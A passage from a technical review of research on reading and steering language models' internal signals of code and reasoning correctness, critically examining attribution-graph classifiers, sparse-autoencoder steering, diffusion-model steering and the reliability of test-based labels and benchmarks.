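| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.560 | 0.702 | 80% |

The graph classifier had the highest AUROC on every task, by a wide margin on the first two, but it would still produce many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps, only about 3% of the flagged steps in arithmetic would be wrong. On GSM8K, about 8% would be wrong, barely above the 6.6% from flagging every step.

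The comparison with probes is less convincing than it looks, because the probes are close to chance here, whereas probes on code have often reached AUROCs above 0.8. For Boolean problems and GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues selected layer 0 for the probes, which holds only the token vectors before the model has processed them. This suggests that the probes learned little, possibly because there were so few wrong steps (only about 250 in the Boolean data). A stronger probe might have closed part of the gap.

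It is also unclear how much the structure of the graph contributes. Leaving out the statistics that describe its shape lowered the AUROC on arithmetic only from 0.925 to 0.909. Leaving out the node statistics lowered it to 0.883, and leaving out the overall statistics lowered it to 0.896. The three groups overlap a lot, and some of the signal might be available from feature activations alone, without the edges.

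Part of the signal exists before the model writes the step. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph at the end of the previous step instead, the AUROC was 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.703 on GSM8K, where it was no worse than with the original graph. As with probes on the prompt, the classifier may partly detect that a hard step is coming. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, because the classifier still outperformed the baselines among arithmetic problems with the same number of operators.

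### Whether error patterns carry over

If wrong steps had a common signature, a classifier trained on one task should also work on another. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test task.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
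| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

The patterns mostly did not carry over from one task to another. Only the classifier trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean problems beat the best baseline, and two of the six pairings of training and test tasks did worse than guessing. Even arithmetic and GSM8K, which both involve calculation, had little in common. Training on all three tasks together worked well for arithmetic and GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several patterns, but it needs labelled examples from each task.

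Zhao and colleagues also used their graphs to correct two wrong answers. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. When they set a highly active feature associated with multiplication to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer. This shows that the feature affected the output, but two chosen examples don't show how often such a repair would work. Suppressing the feature may also make the model less likely to multiply in general, which would cause errors where multiplication is the right next step.

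The method also requires a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train one transcoder per layer, each with 131,072 features, and each step needs its own graph. They present the method as a research tool, not a practical way to check answers.

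## CodeCircuit: judging lines of code by their attribution graphs

He and colleagues adapted this method to code in CodeCircuit. Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, wrote solutions to MBPP tasks in Python, Java and C++. The researchers built an attribution graph for each line and trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether the line was correct. Within each language, the classifier reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.80, much better than the baselines. But the labelling rule makes later lines more likely to count as wrong, so a classifier that only measured a line's position in the program might also do well.

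### From a line of code to a prediction

MBPP is a Python benchmark, so He and colleagues translated its task descriptions to get matching sets for Java and C++. They prompted the model to write only code, without comments or explanations. The final datasets contain 1,447 lines of Python, 3,126 of Java and 3,423 of C++.

The researchers built the graphs with the free circuit-tracing library mentioned earlier and transcoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection. Transcoders are usually trained on a model's activity on ordinary text rather than on instructions and answers, which could be a problem for an instruction-tuned model. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by training their transcoders further on conversations. After the extra training, the AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.720 on GSM8K and fell from 0.925 to 0.914 on arithmetic, so the mismatch probably matters little.

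Each CodeCircuit graph starts from at most ten likely next tokens and traces them back through at most 8,192 features. After pruning the graph, the researchers summarised it as 23 numbers, plus a count of the features left in each layer. The list closely follows the one for reasoning steps. One entry is the length of the shortest path from an input token to the output, which they used to measure how directly the prompt affects the prediction. If pruning has cut every such path, this number is −1.

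The classifier is again an ensemble of decision trees that takes only the summary numbers as input. The trees are gradient-boosted, meaning training adds small trees one at a time, each correcting some of the remaining errors.

### Results within each language

The table gives results for classifiers trained and tested on the same language, with wrong lines as the positive class. The baseline is the best of eight for that language.

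| Language | Wrong lines | CodeCircuit, AUROC | Best baseline, AUROC | CodeCircuit, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18.4% | 0.799 | 0.514 | 77.8% |
| Java | 38.3% | 0.681 | 0.575 | 79.7% |
| C++ | 33.2% | 0.722 | 0.591 | 80.5% |

All the baselines have AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.59, so CodeCircuit clearly detects something that they miss. However, they are weak baselines. Five use only the model's next-token probabilities at a single position, so they measure the model's certainty at one token, not over the whole line. The other three mostly use changes in the hidden states from layer to layer. Some of the eight are also nearly the same score, since the AUROCs of highest token probability and perplexity match to within 0.0001 in every language, as do those of entropy and one of the hidden-state methods.

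More importantly, unlike CodeCircuit, none of the baselines learns from labelled lines. Zhao and colleagues included trained probes in their comparison, but He and colleagues did not, so it is unclear whether the graphs add any information beyond the hidden states. The line-level LSTM in Klassert's thesis, which used hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.74 for Qwen3-Coder. This score is within the range of CodeCircuit's results and required no transcoders or graphs, but the two are not directly comparable because the models, tasks and labels differ.

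The FPR@95 values would mean many false alarms in practice. If 18.4% of the 1,447 Python lines are wrong, there are 266 wrong lines and 1,181 right ones. A threshold that catches 253 of the wrong lines (95%) also flags about 919 right ones. Only 22% of the flagged lines are wrong, barely more than the 18.4% among all lines. About 5% of the 275 unflagged lines are wrong. By the same calculation, 43% of flagged lines are wrong for Java and 37% for C++, compared with 38% and 33% among all lines.

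CodeCircuit looks better if a developer checks only the most suspicious lines. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and an uninformative score would have an AUPR equal to the share of wrong lines. CodeCircuit's AUPR is 0.548 for Python, 0.568 for Java and 0.646 for C++, well above those shares. Its highest scores are more reliable than you would expect from the FPR@95, but a developer who checked only the lines with those scores would miss many wrong lines.

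### What GPT-4o's labels mean

A failed test doesn't show which line of a program caused the failure. CodeCircuit therefore gives GPT-4o the task and the program and asks it to label each line 1 or 0. A line with a syntax error gets 0. If a line is valid code but violates the task, that line and every line after it get 0.

The full faulty odd-elements program might have six lines: the function's first line, `total = 0`, the loop, the test for odd numbers, the addition and `return total`. The fault is in the third line, where the loop's range starts at 1. Under the rule, lines three to six all count as wrong, although the last three could appear unchanged in a correct program. The label therefore shows whether the program has gone wrong by a given line, which is useful to know but is not the same as finding the faulty line.

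Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem with reasoning steps. Four of them checked about 700 steps by hand, with at least two people per step. They agreed with each other on 87.3% of the steps, and the human consensus agreed with the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, on 84.1%. Most steps are correct, so even careless labels would often match. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was only 0.42 between people and 0.26 between people and the judge. Most disagreements were about steps after a first error. The researchers left such steps out of their data, whereas CodeCircuit's rule keeps the corresponding lines and labels them wrong.

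The labels also limit what the results can show about functional correctness. CodeCircuit aims to assess code without tests or external judges, but its classifier learns to predict labels from an external judge, GPT-4o. If GPT-4o overlooks a certain kind of fault, the classifier will learn to label such lines correct and will score higher on the test data for doing so. MBPP comes with tests, so one could check how many of the Python programs that GPT-4o accepted in full pass them.

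### How well a line number would do

Suppose a model writes ten five-line programs. Six are right throughout, and the other four first go wrong at lines 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Every line after the first wrong one also counts as wrong. In the table, each line's score is its line number. The last column gives the number of right lines that one wrong line at that position outranks, with each tie counted as half.

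| Line number | Right lines | Wrong lines | Right lines outranked by each wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 23 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 37 |

The 10 wrong lines and 40 right ones make 400 pairs. The wrong line ranks higher in 14.5 + 2 × 23 + 3 × 30.5 + 4 × 37 = 300 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. In this invented example, 20% of the lines are wrong, which is close to the share in the real Python data, and the AUROC is not far below CodeCircuit's 0.799. Within a single faulty program, the line number would separate the right lines from the wrong ones perfectly, because all the right ones come first.

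CodeCircuit's summary numbers don't include the line number, but the classifier could probably estimate it from them. Transcoder features are active separately at each token position, so the number of active features in the unpruned graph should grow with the amount of text. The unpruned graph also has one error node for every layer and position. If the graph for a line covers the task and all the code up to that line, later lines will have larger graphs. The number of edges, the density and the path lengths can also change with graph size. The estimate would be imperfect because task descriptions vary in length.

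Java and C++ might be affected more than Python because GPT-4o had to label every line, which would include lines with only a closing brace. A brace is rarely the error itself, so its label would depend almost entirely on the lines before it.

This objection applies less to the method Zhao and colleagues used for reasoning steps, which drops everything after the first wrong step. Suppose the same were done with lines of code, and each line had a 10% chance of being wrong when all the lines before it were right. Then 10% of the remaining lines would be wrong at every position, and the line number would predict errors with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Real error rates may still vary with position, but the labelling would no longer create a pattern by itself.

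Dropping the same lines from CodeCircuit's data would therefore be a good test. A simpler one would be to train a classifier on only the line number and the number of tokens so far. CodeCircuit doesn't report such a baseline, but its code is public, so other researchers could add one. Replacing the trees with logistic regression might also help, because its weights are easier to inspect. When Zhao and colleagues did this on the reasoning tasks, the AUROC fell only from 0.925 to 0.895 on arithmetic and rose slightly on GSM8K. If most of the weight for code fell on numbers that grow with length, the positional explanation would become much more likely.

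A classifier can rely heavily on position when it has access to it. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a classifier that judges written reasoning from a graph whose nodes are the steps. A step's relative position accounted for 54.9% of feature importance in correct solutions and 22.8% in incorrect ones. This result only makes the objection more plausible, because the graphs are not attribution graphs and the task is not code.

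As further evidence, He and colleagues used PCA to plot the graph summaries in two dimensions. They describe the right lines as a dense group within the wider spread of wrong ones, and they also describe a region that contains only right lines. They call this consistent with the plots for reasoning steps, but Zhao and colleagues describe the reverse, with the wrong steps as the dense group inside the spread of correct ones. One of the PCA directions could also easily be the size of the graph.

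### Lines from the same program

He and colleagues do not say whether lines from one program could appear in both the training and the test data. Two neighbouring lines share nearly all the text before them, so their graphs may have similar summaries. They also usually share a label, because a valid program changes from right to wrong at most once under the labelling rule. A classifier could then score well on a test line by matching it to training lines from the same program. Splitting steps from one solution in this way would matter less for the reasoning data, because at most one step per solution is wrong there and a neighbouring step's label is little help in predicting the label of a test step.

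The baselines' AUPR values hint that the researchers picked whole programs for the test sets rather than individual lines. For Python, most baselines have an AUROC very close to 0.5, so their AUPR should be close to the share of wrong lines. That share is 18.4% in the full dataset, but most of the AUPRs are between 0.25 and 0.29. For C++, the baselines based on token probability have AUPRs of about 0.28, where 0.33 or more would be expected. The test sets therefore probably have a different share of wrong lines from the full datasets. Differences this large would be unlikely if the researchers had picked a fifth of the lines individually at random. They could more easily arise from picking whole programs, since a few faulty programs contribute many wrong lines.

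This is weak evidence that the researchers kept programs together, because an AUPR can differ from the share of wrong lines for other reasons too. If 25% of the Python test lines were wrong, the false-alarm calculation would show 29% of the flags to be correct instead of 22%, which is still only a little better than flagging every line.

### Why longer programs gave better results

He and colleagues also compared Python programs of 10, 20 and 30 lines. CodeCircuit's AUROC rose with length from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92, while the baseline that uses the highest token probability stayed flat. They suggest that longer programs produce richer internal activity, which gives the classifier more information. If so, the method would be most reliable on long programs, which are also the hardest to check by hand.

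The positional explanation also predicts a rise. In a long program, the lines after a fault can be far from the right lines near the beginning, so the line number separates them better. Suppose again that each line has a fixed chance of being the first to go wrong:

| Chance at each line | Line number's AUROC, 10-line programs | 30-line programs |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.82 |

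With a 4% chance, about 20% of the lines in ten-line programs are wrong, similar to the Python data as a whole, and the increase is 6 points, about half of CodeCircuit's gain. With a 10% chance, the increase is 11 points, nearly the full gain, but 41% of the lines in ten-line programs are wrong. Position could therefore explain a good part of the rise. Position alone doesn't reach 0.92 in either case, so under these assumptions CodeCircuit's score must also depend on something else. That could be a real signal of correctness or overlap between training and test programs, which would also help more when each program has more lines.

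The flat baseline doesn't help decide between these explanations, because under either one there is no obvious reason for a model's certainty about one token to change with the line number. The arithmetic experiment in Zhao and colleagues is more informative. They describe their classifier's advantage as consistent, not growing, when the problems went from five operators to ten. This would be expected if the labels after the first error caused the rise in CodeCircuit, but doubling the number of operators is also a smaller change than tripling the length of a program.

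The number of long programs is also unclear. The full MBPP benchmark has 974 tasks, including 500 in its test set. Even if the Python dataset covered only those 500, it would have fewer than three lines per task. CodeCircuit's overall AUROC for Python, 0.799, is about the same as its result for ten-line programs, which also suggests that longer programs were rare. Even if 30-line programs made up a third of the dataset, there would be only 16 of them, so a few unusual programs could change the AUROC considerably.

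The researchers' limit on prompt length makes the 30-line result even harder to interpret. They skipped prompts longer than 550 characters to keep the tracing manageable, and the fixed instructions take up about 140 characters. If the limit covers the instructions, the task and the code so far, a 30-line program would have to average less than 14 characters per line, even with no task description. Python lines are usually longer than that. The limit may instead apply only to the text before the code, or the comparison by length may have used different settings. If the limit does cover the code, the main results come almost entirely from very short programs and the early lines of longer ones.

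### Computing cost and later work

He and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the amount of computation it requires. Tracing a single line can involve up to 8,192 features, processed in batches of 64, so it can take 128 backward passes through the model. A 30-line program can take nearly 4,000. A probe, by comparison, needs only a weighted sum of hidden states that the model has already computed.

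The computing requirements are still manageable for research on a small model. The researchers used a single GPU, and according to the library's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, Gemma 2 2B can run on the 15 GB GPUs in Google's Colab service. Larger models and longer inputs need more computing resources. He and colleagues propose tracing only the critical points in a program and approximating the most computationally demanding part of the calculation. Tracing only loops and conditions, for example, would save a lot of computation but could miss faults in ordinary assignments.

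Nobody appears to have published a replication of CodeCircuit or a reply to it. The closest later work, *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), compares the attribution graphs of right and wrong answers that a model gives using retrieved documents. One of its six measures is the longest directed path in the graph, which the researchers interpret as a sign of multi-step reasoning. They also took their labels from a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, but each answer has its own label, so the labels do not carry an error forward from one line to the next.

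## Changing the internal signal to change the code

A probe or a graph classifier can show that a signal accompanies correct code, but not that the model uses the signal to write that code. To find out whether it does, researchers change the signal while the model is generating code, which they call steering, and then test the resulting programs. If the signal helps produce correct code, strengthening it should turn some wrong programs into correct ones. If it is only a by-product, changing it should have little effect, though researchers can still read it.

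Researchers need to count both the programs that a change to the hidden states repairs and any correct programs it breaks. They also need to compare the change with one of the same size in a random direction, because any large disturbance of the hidden states changes what the model writes.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for individual features related to correctness in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, before instruction tuning. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder like a transcoder's, but it rebuilds the hidden state h that it receives instead of imitating an MLP. In these autoencoders, a feature is active only if it exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt hidden state ĥ plus a penalty for each active feature:

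L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The penalty encourages each feature to represent one concept, although this doesn't always work. The training uses no correctness labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as sets of linear probes without known labels. It adds that their features may not cover everything in the hidden state, so correctness might not have a feature of its own.

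Tahimic and Cheng used ready-made autoencoders from Gemma Scope, which have about eight times as many features as a hidden state has numbers. The model wrote one program for each MBPP task, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three tests, which were also in the prompt. The researchers read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Like Di Cicco's probe, these features can therefore reflect how hard the problem is for the model, but not a fault in the code.

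They used half of the tasks to select features from all 26 layers, after discarding those that were active on more than 2% of a sample of general text. To predict correctness, they chose the features with the largest t statistic, which is the difference in average activation between right and wrong programs divided by its standard error. (The averages cover only cases where the feature was active.) For steering, they wanted features that switch on for only one kind of program, so they used a separation score:

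s = share of right programs with the feature active − share of wrong programs with it active

The best feature found scored 0.221, about what a feature would score if it were active for 40% of right programs and 18% of wrong ones. It was therefore far from cleanly separating the two.

### How well the features detect wrong code

Tahimic and Cheng report that the feature for predicting wrong code reached an F1 of 0.821, while the one for predicting right code reached only 0.504. They conclude that the model represents wrong code as a detectable anomaly but has no comparable representation of right code. A simpler explanation for the gap in scores is that wrong programs were much more common.

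| Feature and model | Share of programs in the predicted class | F1 of the feature | F1 of always predicting that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code, base model | 70.1% | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Right code, base model | 29.9% | 0.504 | 0.460 |
| Wrong code, instruction-tuned model | 61.6% | 0.772 | 0.762 |

In the base model, the feature for wrong code did slightly worse than flagging every program as wrong. The feature for right code improved more over its constant rule. Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6, a weak signal.

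The reported percentages all fit a test set of 388 programs, 116 right and 272 wrong. With a recall of 0.985 and a precision of 0.703, the feature for wrong code must have flagged about 381 of the 388. Its F1 rose to as much as 0.986 at higher temperatures, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness. But flagging every program would give the same F1 if about 97% of them were wrong, which is plausible for a small base model at a high temperature.

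### Steering fixes some programs and breaks more

To steer the model, Tahimic and Cheng added a multiple of a feature's direction d (its column of the decoder matrix) to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αd

For the feature associated with correct code, α was set to 29, the value that fixed the most wrong programs in a separate set of tasks. In one case, the model had to write a program that counts how often each character occurs in a string. Its original program gave every character a count of 0, and the program it wrote with steering counted them correctly.

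Overall, steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. In a test set of 388, that means 11 fixed and 17 broken, so the pass rate fell from 29.9% to 28.4%. If a share p of programs is right before steering, the gains and losses balance when

(1 − p) × 4.04% = p × 14.66%

p = 4.04 / (4.04 + 14.66) = 21.6%

Steering every program therefore helps only if fewer than about 22% of the programs were correct to begin with. The table shows the effect on 1,000 programs, assuming the two rates stay the same.

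| Right before steering | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 15 | +22 |
| 300 | 28 | 44 | −16 |
| 600 | 16 | 88 | −72 |

The rates would probably differ for other tasks and models. The researchers also chose α without considering how many correct programs it would break, so a smaller value might give a better balance.

They suggest steering only when the feature for wrong code predicts a failure. By the same calculation, this would help only if more than 78.4% of the flagged programs were wrong, but the feature's precision was 70.3%. Selective steering would also have left only about three of the 116 right programs unsteered. A better detector could make it worthwhile, but even a perfect one would raise the pass rate by less than 3 percentage points, from 116 to 127 programs out of 388.

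It is also unclear how many of the 11 repairs are due to this particular feature. One of the researchers' significance tests compares the 4.04% with a baseline of exactly 0%, which a single repair would be enough to reject. Another test makes a fairer comparison, with an unrelated control feature. However, disturbing the model in an unrelated way can also fix programs. When the researchers removed the control feature from the model's weights in a different experiment, 5.5% of the wrong programs became right, more than steering had fixed. In a small share of failures, the model may have been so close to writing a correct program that almost any change to it could fix the result.

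Steering toward wrong code was less informative. The researchers needed a much larger α, 287, and the model then repeated the digit 8. This probably shows only that a very large α disrupts generation.

### Removing the feature and measuring attention

Tahimic and Cheng also changed every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state so that it could no longer write along d:

W′ = W − W dᵀd

Removing the feature used for steering toward correct code broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for the control feature. This is strong evidence that the model uses the feature, but the damaged outputs were often only comments or empty text, so the feature might be necessary for writing any code, correct or not. The tokens it makes more probable are mainly spaces, tabs and comment symbols, which also suggests this.

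The researchers then measured how steering changed the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to each part of the prompt. Attention to the test cases rose by 14.6 percentage points when they steered toward correct code and fell by 12.7 points when they steered toward incorrect code. Attention to the problem description fell slightly in both cases. They conclude that successful code generation depends on attending to the tests, and recommend prompts that prioritize test examples over long descriptions.

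The attention data don't establish this. Fewer programs were correct overall when attention shifted toward the tests, and the push that shifted attention away from them was so large that the output was meaningless. Test examples may well help, particularly since they also give the function's name and arguments in these prompts. A more direct way to find out would be to remove the tests or shorten the description and compare pass rates.

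The features kept some of their effect after instruction tuning, which raised the model's pass rate to 38.4%. With the same feature and α, steering fixed 2.93% of the wrong programs, or about 7 of 239. For a net gain, it would have to break fewer than 7 of the 149 right ones, a rate below 4.7%. Tahimic and Cheng take this as evidence that instruction tuning reuses mechanisms from the base model. That is plausible for the steering feature, but seven repairs are not much evidence, and the feature for wrong code was barely better than flagging every program as wrong.

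### One repaired binary search

CodeCircuit's intervention targeted a specific mistake instead of correctness in general. Gemma-2-2B-IT had to write a binary search that returns the position of a target in a sorted list, or the position where it should be inserted if it is missing. The program keeps two bounds, `low` and `high`, and loops while `low <= high`. If the middle value is too large, the program should set `high = mid - 1`, but the model wrote `high = mid`.

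On the list [2] with target 1, both bounds start at 0, so `mid` is also 0. The value at that position, 2, is larger than 1, so the program sets `high` to `mid`, which leaves it at 0, and the loop never ends. With `mid - 1`, `high` becomes −1, the loop stops and the program correctly returns 0. The faulty program still finishes on some inputs, such as target 3, where `low` moves to 1 and the loop stops.

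He and colleagues traced the mistake to one transcoder feature in the middle layers, which they interpreted as a "greedy matching" heuristic. When they set this feature to zero and generated the code again, the model wrote `high = mid - 1` and the program was correct. They also mention successful repairs from strengthening features related to variable binding, but don't say how many.

If the rest of the run was unchanged, the case shows that the feature influenced what the model wrote after `mid` in this program, but not that the feature represents greedy matching. `high = mid` is correct in another common version of binary search, which repeats while `low < high` and starts with `high` one position past the end of the list. The feature might instead have favoured that version, and suppressing the feature would then have had the same effect.

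A control with random features would help a lot, because if `mid` and `mid - 1` were almost equally likely, suppressing many other features might also have produced the correct line. Researchers could suppress, say, 100 other active features with a similar influence on the output, one at a time, and count how often this repairs the program. They would also need to apply the original intervention to correct programs to see how many it breaks. Without these figures, one successful case is a useful demonstration but doesn't show how often the method works.

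The repair is also little evidence that CodeCircuit can detect faulty lines, because suppressing one feature doesn't test whether any of the classifier's summary numbers affects correctness.

### Steering diffusion models

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion language models in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. Instead of writing code strictly from left to right, a diffusion model starts with a sequence of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, so it can work on many parts of a program at once. A signal that appears partway through might therefore still be useful for changing the code. Four of the models have up to about 8 billion parameters, one has 1.4 billion active parameters, and the sixth has about 102 billion parameters, far more than most models studied in this field.

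The researchers averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the answer and used the difference between the means for passing and failing programs as the correctness direction. The best layer's within-problem AUROC ranged from about 0.68 for Stable-DiffCoder to 0.82 for the largest model, LLaDA-flash. These values may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the best layer on the same data they used to calculate them.

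One experiment tested whether the signal was only about style. It used programs with small changes, such as `<` replaced with `<=`, and compared those that passed the tests with those that failed. For DiffuCoder-7B, the signal separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.670 on MBPP+ and 0.692 on HumanEval+ (versions of MBPP and HumanEval with more tests). The signal therefore remains when the programs look almost the same, though it is weaker than in another experiment, where the AUROC was 0.842 on DiffuCoder's own attempts.

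The probe had no consistent advantage over output confidence. For DiffuCoder, the probe reached 0.842, compared with 0.838 for a confidence score based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the token probabilities are. This comparison covers only 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe reached 0.677, compared with 0.703 for output confidence.

Miglani and colleagues then steered DiffuCoder along the correctness direction. Without steering, its code passed 43.3% of the time. Steering it by the same amount in random directions gave an average of 42.9%. Steering it toward passing code lowered the rate to 38.8%, and steering it toward failing code lowered the rate to 29.8%.

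In a second experiment with 30 tasks, they also tried changing only the positions that were still masked. They trained another direction to make the tokens of reference solutions more likely.

| Change to the hidden states | Programs that pass | Programs that compile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Toward passing, all positions | 14 | 24 |
| Toward failing, all positions | 5 | 16 |
| Toward passing, masked positions only | 15 | 25 |
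| Toward failing, masked positions only | 10 | 21 |
| Random direction, all positions | 15 | 22 |
| Opposite of the random direction, all positions | 14 | 24 |
| Random direction, masked positions only | 16 | 25 |
| Trained direction, all positions | 5 | 9 |

A difference of one task isn't meaningful here, because repeated runs without steering gave different pass counts in an earlier experiment. But steering toward failing code reduced the number of passing programs by ten, while steering in random directions reduced it by at most one. The direction therefore seems to affect the output in a way that random ones don't. It may not affect correctness specifically, because the number of programs that compiled also fell by ten, so some of the failures could come from garbled code rather than faulty logic.

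The trained direction did even worse than the direction toward passing code, although it was meant to make correct solutions more likely. The researchers trained it on only two groups of four reference solutions, so it may have captured tokens specific to those programs.

Adding random noise to the hidden states also lowered the probe's AUROC, but DiffuCoder's pass rate stayed fairly stable. The model may depend little on the signal that the probe reads, or it may depend on that signal but correct for the noise in later layers.

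### Why a readable signal may be hard to use

Outside functional correctness, probes have also detected errors that steering did little to correct. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe detected wrong reasoning with an AUROC of 0.787, but steering against the error direction improved accuracy by at most 4%, and strong steering lowered it by 6% for a 3-billion-parameter model. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which covers seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, steering along a probe's direction corrected none of the false factual answers at any of six strengths.

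Some of these failures may be due to the method. A probe's weights are chosen to separate two classes, and the best direction for separating them isn't necessarily the best one for moving from one to the other. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) compares steering with a probe's weights to steering with the difference between the classes' means, as ways to avoid security flaws in code. The probe's weights consistently worked worse. The choice of direction can't explain the results for DiffuCoder, because Miglani and colleagues used the difference between the means.

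Miglani and colleagues suggest that correctness is too general a target. The binary search needed `- 1` after `mid`, while the odd-elements program needed a different starting point for its loop. A single direction from "wrong" to "right" doesn't specify which edit to make. But steering often works when the same change suits every program. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) reports that adding one direction can make a model use a particular programming language or library, sometimes even when the prompt asks for another. Strong steering lowered output quality in that study too.

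Another possible reason is that information can be present in a form that later layers can't use. Chen and colleagues found such a gap when models predicted the one-digit output of a short program, as described at the start. They also tested whether moving the information would help. For some wrong answers, a probe could find the right digit in an early hidden state, but the model's remaining layers never produced it. The researchers mixed that early state into a layer near the end of the model:

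h′ = 0.7 × h(late) + 0.3 × h(early)

This corrected 22 to 38% of the wrong answers in this group, depending on the type of program. Of the answers that were already right, 84 to 100% stayed right. In another group, the model had formed a usable answer but lost it in later layers. Mixing the earlier state back in, two layers later, corrected 47.8% of these cases on average, but it also made 4 to 40% of previously right answers wrong.

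These repair rates are much higher than the 4% from steering, but the interventions are quite different, and predicting a single digit is much simpler than writing code. The early hidden state contains information about the answer to one program, whereas a correctness direction is the same for all programs. Chen and colleagues also needed to know the right answer to choose which hidden state to move, so their method can't repair a program whose correct output is unknown.

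They also moved information between two versions of the same computation, one written as a loop and the other as separate statements. (The discussion of transfer covers similar swaps on a model's verdict about a program.) In 70 pairs, the model had given a wrong answer for the version without a loop. Copying the outputs of two late MLP layers from the loop version corrected 13 of these answers. The researchers tried copying from an unrelated program at only one of the two layers, so the fairest comparison for final answers is at that layer, where the matching program corrected one and the unrelated program corrected none. The effect on the model's preference for the right digit is clearer. At the same layer, copying from the matching program closed 59.8% of the gap in this preference between the two versions, compared with 29.5% for the unrelated program.

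## Comparison with execution tests and LLM judges

A signal that doesn't help steer a model can still be useful for checking code if it adds to existing methods or needs fewer resources. The main existing methods are running the program on tests and asking a language model whether the program is correct.

### Errors in the tests become errors in the labels

Most of the predictors described so far learned from test results, so gaps in the tests affect both their training and their evaluation. Suppose that 50 of 100 programs are correct, and that the tests pass all 50 but also 5 faulty ones. A detector that recognised every fault would give those 5 the same low score as the 45 programs that fail. Its AUROC against the test results would be (50 + 5/2) / 55 = 0.95. A predictor that had learned to score the 5 faulty programs as highly as the correct ones could reach 1.0, despite missing those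 5 faults.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu et al., 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which added many more tests to HumanEval's problems. Some programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Miglani and colleagues used this extended benchmark, called HumanEval+.

Tests can also fail correct programs. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, drawn from the history of real software projects, that require a model to add a feature and pass its tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark, but OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after the audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, confirmed 200 of these as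 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, five per task, identified 249 (34.1%). The true number could be higher, because the closer review covered only the flagged tasks.

Some of the tests were too strict, requiring details that the task description didn't mention. Others checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this second problem as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate, informal audit of the whole set by one person, who found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, for example because a test required an exact class name. That figure doesn't include tests that are too lenient, so it is compatible with OpenAI's.

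Models nevertheless pass many of the broken tasks. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate corresponds to 587 tasks, but the benchmark has only 482 tasks left after removing those the engineers considered broken. A model with this score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, either because the tests were lenient or because it guessed or remembered details missing from the description.

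The audit doesn't cover the benchmarks used for most probes in this field. Overly strict tests are probably rarer in LiveCodeBench, because competition problems usually specify the exact input and output format. BigCodeBench's library tasks may leave more room for disagreement. If some programs fail there because of requirements missing from the prompt, neither a judge nor a probe could be expected to detect those failures.

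### What a failed test provides

A failed test gives a counterexample, such as the list [5, 8, 7, 1] for the faulty odd-elements program. Any developer can rerun the program on that input, check the expected answer against the task to see whether the test itself is wrong, and trace the program to the point where it fails.

A probe's score doesn't show an input that makes the program fail. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that OPENIA doesn't identify the type or location of an error, so developers still need tests or other tools to find the cause. Klassert's line-level probes narrow down the location, but they don't show a failing input either.

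Running a program can also reveal errors that depend on particular inputs. Of the error types that Bui and colleagues compared, OPENIA did worst on programs that tried to read past the end of a list, with an F1 of 0.73, against 0.82 on programs that simply gave a wrong answer. They suggest that reading past the end of a list depends on values that exist only when the program runs. Only 19 programs had this error, so the difference could be due to chance.

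### How accurate LLM judges are

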